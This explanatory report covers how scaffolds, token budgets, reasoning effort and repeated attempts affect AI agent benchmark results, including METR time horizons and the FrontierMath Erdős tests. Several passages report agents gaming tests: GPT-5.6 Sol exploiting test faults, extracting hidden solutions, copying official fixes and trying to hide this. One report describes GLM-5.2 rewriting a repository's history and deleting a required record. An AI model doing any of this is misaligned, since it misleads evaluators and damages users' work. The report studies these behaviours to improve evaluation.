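In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) carried out 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. On two of these, they ran the same models with both a scaffold designed for the benchmark and a general one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench result is much stronger evidence of a difference, because if the scaffolds were equally good and the comparisons independent, one or the other would win at least eleven of twelve about 0.6% of the time, and at least nine about 15% of the time.

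The general scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so the specialised scaffolds may owe some of their advantage to higher spending. Spending is still a poor measure of scaffold quality. On a benchmark of web browsing tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their scores differed by two percentage points. The two combinations used different models, so the scaffold alone may not explain the ninefold difference in cost. Kapoor and colleagues also found that Claude models did better with one browsing scaffold and OpenAI models with the other, so choosing the best scaffold for one model may put another at a disadvantage.

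Some of the available gains come from fixing technical problems. Kapoor and colleagues examined logs from three benchmarks and found that agents had met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. These obstacles may not have caused the failures. But someone who cares about one task can find and remove them, while a tester with thousands of runs may never notice them.

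### Keeping the best of many attempts

METR's RE-Bench consists of open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster. Agents get a score that can improve gradually, and on most tasks they can see it while they work. A single attempt typically stops improving after a while. The best score over many attempts kept rising as METR's researchers collected more data, though they had expected it to level off too. Joel Becker (2026), in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, argues that a simple scaffold could turn this into better performance by running independent attempts one after another and submitting the highest-scoring solution. On this view, the plateau of a single attempt is a poor guide to what the model can achieve with a large budget.

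Becker thinks that many other benchmarks understate agents for similar reasons. On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a small language model, but some stop after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tend to score higher, though this may be partly because agents continue when they are making progress and stop when they are stuck. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, an agent spends at most a few dollars on a task that might cost hundreds of dollars in human labour. Becker did not rerun these benchmarks with larger budgets.

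A reader of the post objected that keeping the best of *k* attempts usually brings logarithmic returns at best. For example, if scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten attempts averages about 65, the best of a hundred about 75, and the best of a thousand about 82. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before. An actor with plenty of money may still find this worthwhile. But the method needs a reliable score, and an attacker on a live system may get no signal until the attack succeeds or fails. Becker says that METR does not yet know which kinds of work benefit from many more tokens.

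### METR's tests of Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR tested whether the products that AI companies have spent years refining beat a tester's simple loop. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. METR estimated a time horizon for each combination, then recalculated the estimates on many random resamples of its data (bootstrapping) to see how often each product came out ahead.

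Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what you would expect if the two scaffolds were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Triframe is better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In earlier tests with other models, METR had also seen no major improvement from products like Claude Code and Codex.

A small budget might have hidden an advantage. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million, and Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at the cap. METR therefore repeated that test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary estimate barely changed. UK AISI's cyber agents kept gaining over a similar range, so this result may depend on the tasks or the scaffold.

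The comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. On an earlier set of tasks, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Running both scaffolds on the same tasks should cancel some of this noise, but probably not enough for an improvement of, say, 20% to be detectable.

The logs also suggest that the products could have done better. Their makers designed them mainly to work with a person checking the output, but METR ran them without one. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could bring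 moderate gains. METR also did not test GPT-5-Codex, which may be better suited to Codex, but it doubts that using this model would more than double the time horizon.

METR's result is compatible with the large gap on ARC-AGI-3. METR's plain scaffolds gave the models a workable loop and suitable tools, while the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold kept deleting information the model needed. Replacing a scaffold with a serious fault can raise a score enormously, but switching between adequate scaffolds may change it very little.

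### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

A more capable model might organise its own work and depend less on the scaffold. Starace (2026) tested this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registering his predictions before collecting data. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, file reading and reasoning. Starace ran five models on 139 questions, 53 at the easier Level 1 and 86 at Level 2. Each model had three attempts per question with each of three scaffolds. These were ReAct, a planner-executor, and a team in which a planner writes the steps, an actor carries them out and a rater checks the answer. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

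Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffold, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role team at Level 2. Starace had expected the strongest models to show the smallest gaps, and he concludes that the gap is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve.

The 28-point figure leaves out runs that hit a software fault, which affected only the Claude models and mostly the two structured scaffolds. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the gap was 14 points. The fault arose after compaction had removed earlier web links, so it may have affected longer and harder runs more often. If so, the structured scaffolds look better than they are when those runs are left out, and worse than they are when all those runs count as failures.

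The other problem is that ReAct had a full web browser but no text editor, while the structured scaffolds had a web search tool and an editor. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, and the last two columns of the table show the gap between them. All figures are in percentage points and exclude the runs with the software fault.

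| Model | All three scaffolds, Level 1 | All three, Level 2 | Same tools, Level 1 | Same tools, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 22.1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 16.7 | 1.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

With the same tools, the gap at Level 2 falls from 26 points for the weakest Claude model to about one point for the strongest. Starace had predicted this pattern. Gemini is an exception, with a gap of 11 points. Apart from the Gemini result and the two Haiku results, the same-tools gaps are too small to distinguish from zero. Stronger models may therefore depend less on how the scaffold divides up the work, but still need the right tools. Five models are too few to establish this, and Starace ran them all with reasoning switched off, whereas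 someone seeking their best performance would switch it on.

His cost data also show that a better scaffold doesn't have to use more resources. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 9 for the three-role team and 6 for the planner-executor. ReAct also produced the most output tokens. Gemini with the planner-executor was the most accurate combination at Level 2 and had the lowest cost per correct answer.

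In Rodionov's results, whether the gap between scaffolds shrinks with stronger configurations depends on how one measures it. The specialised scaffold beat the baseline by 26 points with the weakest configuration and by 8 with the strongest. But with the strongest configuration, the baseline was only about 10 points short of a perfect score. Measured as a share of the points that the baseline missed, the specialised scaffold's gain rose from 35% to 79%. Near the top of a benchmark, a small gap in points can mean a large difference in how often the agent fails.

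### What engineering adds to tokens

An actor pays for tokens on every run but can reuse a scaffold. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study, and less effort on the rest. At Ord's figure of $120 an hour, that is roughly $10,000 to $14,000 of work. At $60 per run, the upper limit in UK AISI's March tests, the same money would buy 160 to 240 long attempts at a cyber task.

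Whether it is better to spend money on more attempts or on an engineer's time depends on why the agent fails. If it fails by chance, another 160 attempts may well produce a success. If it fails because the scaffold discards information the agent found an hour earlier, all 160 attempts will have the same fault, and an engineer who reads a few logs may be able to fix it in a day. Repairs of this kind produced the largest gains in these experiments and also saved tokens. A careful tester can make the same repairs, so they give a wealthy actor an advantage only if the tester has missed them.

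An attacker's specialisation is harder for a tester to match. A test covers dozens or hundreds of tasks with one scaffold, while an attacker can build tools for a single target and keep adjusting them. In studies by Rodionov and by Kapoor and colleagues, specialised scaffolds usually outperformed general ones. Neither study ran them at equal cost, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from engineering.

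Agents can also use tokens to do some of the engineering themselves. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, found that a small, fixed amount of compute was enough to improve a security agent considerably, without help from people or a stronger model. They used an older open model and a small set of practice tasks, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current systems. More recently, when ARC Prize let Astra run code during the puzzle games, the model wrote its own planners, search programs and small software libraries for individual games. An actor can prepare this way on a copy of the target, where mistakes have no consequences, and then use the improved agent on a live system that may allow only one try.

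## When a larger budget adds little, or adds successes that should not count

### A doubling that changed almost nothing

In January 2026, AI institutes from eight countries and the European Commission published a joint exercise on how to test agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that doubling the token limit on the cyber tasks, from 2.5 million to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. The tasks came from two public capture-the-flag sets: 40 professional-level tasks from Cybench and 79 from Intercode, which proved much easier. Two openly released models, anonymised as Model E and Model F, each attempted every task ten times.

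The testers ran both models on both sets with the 2.5-million-token limit, but they have no 5-million-token data for Model F on Cybench. They simulated the smaller limits, from 10,000 tokens upwards, by truncating the longer runs afterwards. In these simulations, both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens on both sets.

Transcripts suggest that a larger budget would have helped Model E little on Cybench, although it used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. In 55% of Model E's attempts, consecutive reasoning steps were nearly identical, and in 29% it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row. In one run it wrote that it was giving up, then repeated this word for word on the next turn. Model F reached the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts because it usually gave up long before.

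The result covers a single doubling, whereas UK AISI's sweep from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens covered more than four. Even so, the testers would probably have noticed a gain of 5.4 percentage points, as in UK AISI's example, because it would have raised Model E's Cybench successes from about 42 in 400 attempts (about 10%) to about 64. The simulated results extend the flat stretch down to 1 million tokens, so it spans just over two doublings. The exercise has no data on the other three doublings, between 5 million and 50 million.

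The models were also older. The report does not name them, but it cites web pages retrieved in July 2025, so they probably date from mid-2025 or earlier. UK AISI found that older models gained less from large budgets, and Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could understate what more capable models can do. METR's 32-million-token check of Claude Opus 4.5, another null result, used a newer model but different tasks.

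Where more tokens did not help, an actor who needs only one success would have done better to spend money on new attempts than on a longer run. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, as did Model E in 39.

### Higher reasoning effort

A tester can also spend more by raising a model's reasoning effort, a setting that makes it think more at each step and often work for more steps. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks. Higher effort usually raised the overall score, but models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved.

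Each task was run only once at each setting, so these losses are weak evidence that more effort does harm. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore also analysed DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four runs per setting, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. When effort rose from high to extra high, Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost twelve. Chance can explain such losses too, because an agent with a 30% chance of success fails four times in a row 24% of the time. Sun and colleagues say that reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance.

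The tests' time and cost limits may have caused some of the losses. On Terminal-Bench, each model had the same time limits at every effort setting, although higher effort generally takes longer. On SWE-Bench Pro, a correct solution counted as a failure if the run cost more than $5.

In other cases the extra work did damage. On a task that involved cleaning a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort, but at maximum effort it rewrote the repository's history and removed a record that the official check required. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) similarly finds that agents behave differently at higher effort, with more of their reasoning going into looking things up, checking results and recovering from errors, though the size of the change depends on the task.

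Other tests of effort give different results. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) found that higher effort helped both agents it tested. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports identical scores for Claude Opus 5 at all five effort settings on two software tasks, but this is not evidence of a ceiling on what the agent can do, because it already had full marks on both tasks at the default setting. Its score on one task first appeared to be 29 out of 31, but the researchers traced the two missing points to faults in their own checker.

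### Runs that continued past their budget

The most direct way to find out whether a budget held an agent back is to remove it. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) did this with tasks that require an agent to label millions of items or extract information from them. Asking the model about every item would cost far too much, so the agent has to write a program or train a small model instead. Each run had ten hours and 5 million tokens, with stored input counted at a tenth of the normal rate and output at double.

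Ten models each attempted three tasks twice, making 60 runs in all. The budget stopped 21 of them, eight before they had delivered the required file of answers. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated all 21 with the same stated budget but let the agents continue past it. The table compares some of the new averages with each model's score when it was asked about a sample of items one at a time.

| Model and task | Budget enforced | Budget not enforced | Share of one-at-a-time score |
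|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 | Over 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, matching products to searches | 0.198 | 0.272 | 49% |

On the detection task, guessing scores 0.5, and so does delivering no answers. The agents could tell how many tokens they had left, but some managed them badly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol planned to monitor its budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of examples and soon used up the rest of its tokens.

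These gains probably overstate the effect of the budget. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated only runs that had hit the limit, including eight with no complete set of answers, and some of those runs would have done better on a second try even with the same limit. Repeating them once under that limit would have shown how many. However, the agents still believed they had only 5 million tokens, so the reruns do not show how the agents would have planned with a larger budget.

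In the other 39 runs, the agent stopped on its own, in some cases with poor answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read the first 49 lines of a file and, despite a warning that there were more, submitted 49 answers for a set of about 2.6 million items. It had nearly 4.95 million tokens left. With the reruns included, 47 of the 60 runs still fell clearly short of the model's one-at-a-time performance, compared with 48 before.

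### Telling a real ceiling from one made by the test

How the failed attempts ended is a useful first clue to why a capability curve has gone flat.

| What the records show | Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts reach the cap while still making progress | The budget is too small | Raise the cap |
| Attempts reach the cap repeating the same actions | The model is stuck, or the scaffold has lost information | Read the compaction summaries; start fresh attempts |
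| Attempts end early with the agent giving up or repeating an answer | The instructions or a stopping rule | Tell the agent to continue; relax the rule |
| Attempts end in timeouts or tool errors | A time limit or a fault in the test environment | Extend the time; repair the fault |
| Hardly any attempts fail | The tasks are too easy | Use harder tasks |

The share of attempts that reach the cap is, by itself, a poor guide to whether a larger budget would help. Model E reached the cap in 81% of attempts but gained almost nothing from more tokens. A low share may only mean that a stopping rule ended attempts first, as in the SWE-Bench Pro runs by McFadyen and colleagues.

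To check compaction, a tester can read the parts of a run before and after a summary. If the agent retries an attack it had already ruled out, or asks for a password it had already found, the summary left out something important. The agent may then use a larger budget to make the same discoveries several times, and the curve will level off even though the model could go further with better notes.

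Faults in the test environment can look like a limit on ability. On Intercode, a language model that scanned the transcripts flagged failed internet access on almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, but on very few easy ones. On one task, where both models failed all ten attempts, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Another task's instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Part of the Intercode plateau may therefore come from the test environment. However, such automated scans make mistakes, and Seah and colleagues say that agents could still solve the affected tasks in other ways.

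A missing tool also reduces what an agent can do within a given budget. When the testers removed the Python tool on Intercode, the agents found workarounds, such as running Python from the command line, but token use rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Under a tight cap, many of those attempts would have run out of tokens and failed because of the missing tool.

Such problems are common. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from several testers' records. In some tests, tool errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks. In another, a scoring fault led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. The grader can also flatten a curve, which is one possible explanation for the plateau on HealthBench.

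Sometimes changing a model's reasoning setting has no effect. In its study of 6,390 attempts, UK AISI set reasoning to "high" for two models from one developer, but they used almost no reasoning tokens. A tester who compared effort settings on such a model might find no difference and wrongly conclude that more reasoning does not help. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* avoided this mistake by first confirming that all five settings reached the developer's servers and produced different requests.

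After fixing these problems, the tester still has to rerun the failed tasks with a larger budget. If several more doublings of the budget bring no new successes, even though the agent has working tools, keeps its important findings and tries different approaches, the most likely explanation is a real ceiling. That ceiling is for the model with that scaffold, and another scaffold may raise it.

### Leaked answers and lucky guesses

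A larger budget can also make a score too high, because an agent that works longer has more chances to find the answer without solving the task. Sun and colleagues measured this on SWE-Bench Pro. The original test environment contains the software project's history, which sometimes includes the official fix for the bug the agent has to repair. GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high effort.

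Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. The table shows the share of the 44 tasks that Sol solved in each environment.

| Environment | Low effort | Extra high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Corrected | 59.1% | 59.1% |

Higher effort added 16 points in the original environment and nothing in the corrected one. The 16 points amount to seven tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Blocking the internet may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation. At their highest settings, the other models also did worse in the corrected environment, but some still gained from higher effort. Kimi K3, for example, rose from 54.5% at low effort to 70.5% at maximum.

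An agent that reads the official fix may not have needed it. In one run at extra high effort, Sol wrote its own solution, found the official one, and replaced its own file with a copy of it. With reasoning switched off, Sol had solved the same task unaided for about a fifth of the cost. A tester has to block access to the official fix and run the task again to learn what an agent can do on its own.

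Allowing more submissions can let an agent succeed by guessing. In AIME, a mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If one correct answer is enough, an agent allowed 999 submissions could get almost any problem right by trying nearly every possible answer, without doing any mathematics. A flag in a cyber task is usually too long to guess this way.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

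When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test software, extracted solutions it was not meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done.

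The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts, as R&D World reports.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly in three attempts, fails in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. On the longest tasks, such differences can shift the fitted curve a great deal, because few other results fix its position there.

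None of the three ways to score cheating gives the right answer. Counting it as failure treats the model as unable to do a task it might have done honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it may not be able to do. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated would be fair if it cheated at random, but if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts make it look too capable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds that leaving them out also discards data from some of the most informative tasks.

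METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. For a safety assessor, 11.3 hours is the most useful, as a cautious estimate of what the model did without cheating. It is not a strict minimum, since METR may have missed some cheating and counted it as success, and it is certainly not an upper limit. METR did not test whether a larger budget led to more cheating, although Sol's behaviour on SWE-Bench Pro suggests that it could.

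Whether a shortcut should count depends on whether it would exist outside the test. If an agent finds an unintended weakness in the simulated target, the same skill could help a real attacker. If the agent instead reads the answer from the scoring program or, as in a case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, finds the flag in a blog post about the exercise, it has not shown that it can break into anything. An agent that breaks into the scoring program may have shown a dangerous ability, but not the one the task was meant to measure.

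### When feedback is realistic

Oracle feedback is realistic when the user could get the same information by other means. A mathematician can run a proof checker as often as they like, so a test that lets an agent check a thousand proofs can reflect real use. Similarly, a programmer can run code to see whether it crashes, and an attacker with a copy of the target can see whether an exploit works.

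A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug can run the project's existing tests, but usually has no complete set of tests for the fix. Feedback from a benchmark's hidden tests therefore gives the agent information it would not have in ordinary work. Even a solution that passes the hidden tests may not be good enough to use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the SWE-Bench solutions that passed.

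Feedback is least realistic on questions whose answers the user does not know. On Humanity's Last Exam, most of the gain from further submissions depended on oracle feedback, which someone asking a new question of that kind would not have. Even the smaller gain without feedback requires someone who can pick out the correct answer from several. Sun and colleagues similarly note that retrying a task at higher effort only after a failure saves money but needs a reliable check, which many users do not have.

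Some users can get feedback, but only on a few attempts. A chemist can test an agent's proposal in a laboratory, but each experiment may take a week and use up scarce materials. If the chemist can run only five experiments, a test with five submissions and truthful feedback is realistic, while one with 999 submissions would probably overstate what the agent could help the chemist do.

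## Cases in which large sums were spent on a few tasks

Most tests spread their money over hundreds of runs, but a few testers have let agents spend hundreds or thousands of dollars on a single task. If such a run ends in a success that others can verify, it shows that the model can do the task, however much the run cost. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's recent results in research mathematics an "existence proof" in this sense. But one success does not show how often the model would succeed again, on that task or on similar ones. Estimating that also requires knowing about the failures.

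### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. AI systems had solved some by mid-2026, but many of those were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore tested agents on 68 conjectures that Bloom chose in advance from the site's 652 open problems. He included a conjecture only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

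The agent had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It could run Lean and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but it had no internet access. Each model made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, so it would also have solved none with a cap of $200.

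Astra had a larger budget than intended. OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so the scaffold charged for its tokens at Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that ran to the limit had cost $545 to $572 at the true prices. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at those prices. This excluded one success, a $405 disproof of problem 1, which dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. Nearly doubling the budget therefore raised the number of solutions from two to three. The comparison is inexact because Astra could check how much money it had left. When it had spent $300, its budget tool showed only about $160 spent, and it might have worked differently if the tool had shown the correct figure.

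Writing the proofs in Lean also uses up part of the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a result that nobody had yet formalised. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money before it finished the formalisation. Someone who would accept an ordinary written proof might therefore get more for $300 than these scores suggest.

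### More than $220,000 on the same problems

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts on the same problems with the same version of Astra. They allowed larger budgets, varied the agent's configuration and attempted some problems more often than others, an unevenness they attribute to the ad hoc nature of the work and to infrastructure failures. The result is therefore not a score at a higher budget, and it cannot be used to separate the effect of longer runs from that of fresh attempts or a different scaffold.

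In all, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. The table includes the attempts from the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300. With a $100 cap, it would have solved problem 74 in two of six attempts and problem 126 in none. The benchmark attempt at problem 548 failed after at least $545 of spending, but the successful attempt cost $363. A longer run therefore can't explain the success, and either a fresh start or a change in the configuration must have helped. Solving problem 571 cost slightly more than the benchmark attempt's budget allowed, so the budget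 may have mattered there.

Astra never solved the other 63 conjectures. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of them, between two and five each. These failures are weak evidence that Astra can't solve any particular conjecture, because three failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 63%. Together they are stronger evidence, because if Astra had a one-in-three chance per attempt on each of the 56, it would have solved well over half of them.

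These attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or at least $44,000 for each conjecture solved, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run. The 14 successful attempts together cost less than $4,600, so about 98% of the money was spent on attempts that failed.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. At least twelve of the conjectures that Astra failed to solve in these tests were therefore solvable. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it does not show whether Astra could have found them with a larger budget.

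### A program rebuilt for $251

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark, developed with METR, in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can read the documentation, run the original program, and check its version against some of the tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests so that an agent cannot pass by storing the expected outputs.

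Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At Ord's rate of $120 per hour and 40 hours per week, the engineer's time would cost between $9,600 and $81,600.

Many software benchmarks stop an agent after it has spent $1 to $10. If Opus spent its money at an even rate, a $10 cap would have ended this run after about half an hour, and the tester would have recorded a failure. The run is a failure anyway under MirrorCode's strict rule, because a task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001. The remaining test concerns a rarely used command, so someone who needed a working toolkit would probably not care about it.

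MirrorCode's token budgets are also unusually large. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt in its cyber sweep, while the original MirrorCode tests allowed 1 billion on all but the largest programs, with no time limit. UK AISI reports that one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days. One run on a large program took 19 days and cost $2,600, so that limit would have stopped it before it finished.

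The 19-day run shows that an agent can keep working for weeks, but a long run does not always produce a working program. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, but every model failed on the most complex tasks.

The programs are open source, so the models had probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised programs and found that agents rebuilt several that showed no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild some that did. Memorisation therefore does not explain most of the results, though it may have helped. Agents also benefit from an exact specification, because an agent rebuilding a program can compare its version with the original at any time. Someone who wants new software seldom has a finished copy to check against.

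### OpenAI's success curve for one geometry problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+*δ*) such pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that *δ* can be 0.014. Other mathematicians outside OpenAI checked the model's proof.

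OpenAI then measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute. METR cites the curve as an example of measuring the probability of success on a single task. A curve like this adds information beyond the proof itself if it uses only new attempts. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem and succeeds on the first attempt. If the developer makes nine more attempts and counts all ten, the measured rate will average about 12%, instead of the 2% it would average if only the nine new attempts were counted.

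The curve still covers only one problem, which OpenAI studied because a model had already solved it. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement doesn't include the collection's size or the proof's cost. A single attempt at an ordinary budget could easily have failed, and a tester would then have had no reason to draw a curve.

In *Understanding LLM math capabilities via search*, Rybin guesses that the successful run used at most 1 to 2 million tokens, assuming that the full reasoning was 20 times as long as its 120-page summary. If that factor is roughly right, the run needed at most about twice the 1 million tokens that testers usually allow on ordinary FrontierMath problems, and the main expense may have been failed attempts.

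Anthropic employees later said that Claude Mythos could solve the problem too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, they gave it to several isolated copies of the model, had one copy summarise the ideas, and passed the summary to further copies. This suggests that a different scaffold can reveal an ability that nobody had noticed in a model. However, the problem was easier by then, because OpenAI had already announced that the conjecture was false and nobody had to spend money trying to prove it.

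### Money for compute and data

An agent can also spend money on things other than its own tokens. In FrontierML, which the company Induction Labs published in October 2026, agents have 12 hours for each of 21 tasks and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on compute and data. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that in 28% of the runs, agents trained a new model or added newly trained parts to an existing one.

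Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 with a $10 wallet, 52.4 with $50 and 58.8 with $200. It gained about three points each time the wallet doubled, with no sign of levelling off. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained about one point per doubling, rising from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200. A tester who allowed only $10 would have put Opus 20 points ahead of Kimi, but at $200 the gap was 29 points.

EconoTimes says larger budgets helped some models but gives figures for only these two, both of which gained. Kimi's gain is also small for a set of 21 tasks. If the score is an average out of 100, one task that went from near zero to near full marks could account for all of it.

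### The failures behind a published success

Developers tend to publish expensive runs only when they succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that "Successes are announced and failures are not." He also pointed out that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human guidance.

In the Erdős tests, Astra's cheapest solutions to the five problems cost $1,586 in total. A company that published only those runs would appear to have solved five important open problems for that amount, although it had spent about 140 times as much.

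OpenAI gave a similarly low figure in August 2026, when it presented Astra's results on ten other problems. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, it said that the tokens "needed to find solutions" would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices. At Astra's prices, they would cost closer to $4,000. It is unclear from the wording whether the figure includes failed attempts at the ten problems, and it probably excludes other problems that Astra tried and failed to solve. Anyone with their own problem to solve therefore can't use the figure to decide how much to budget.

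An earlier project did publish its failures, and its results would have looked much more impressive without them. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems in a public collection and resolved nine, or 2.5%. The nine statements belonged to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved.

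Listing only the problems an agent solved also inflates its measured success rate on them. If an agent has a 10% chance per attempt and makes three attempts at each of many problems, it will solve about 27% of them at least once, and its average success rate on those will appear to be 37%. Astra's record of one success in three on problems 548 and 571 may well be too high for this reason. The results on problems 74 and 126 are much more reliable. Excluding the benchmark successes, Astra solved problem 74 in all five further attempts and problem 126 in all three. Adamczewski and Bloom also think, after a first look, that its solutions to each of these two problems contain three distinct arguments, so Astra did not depend on finding one particular proof.

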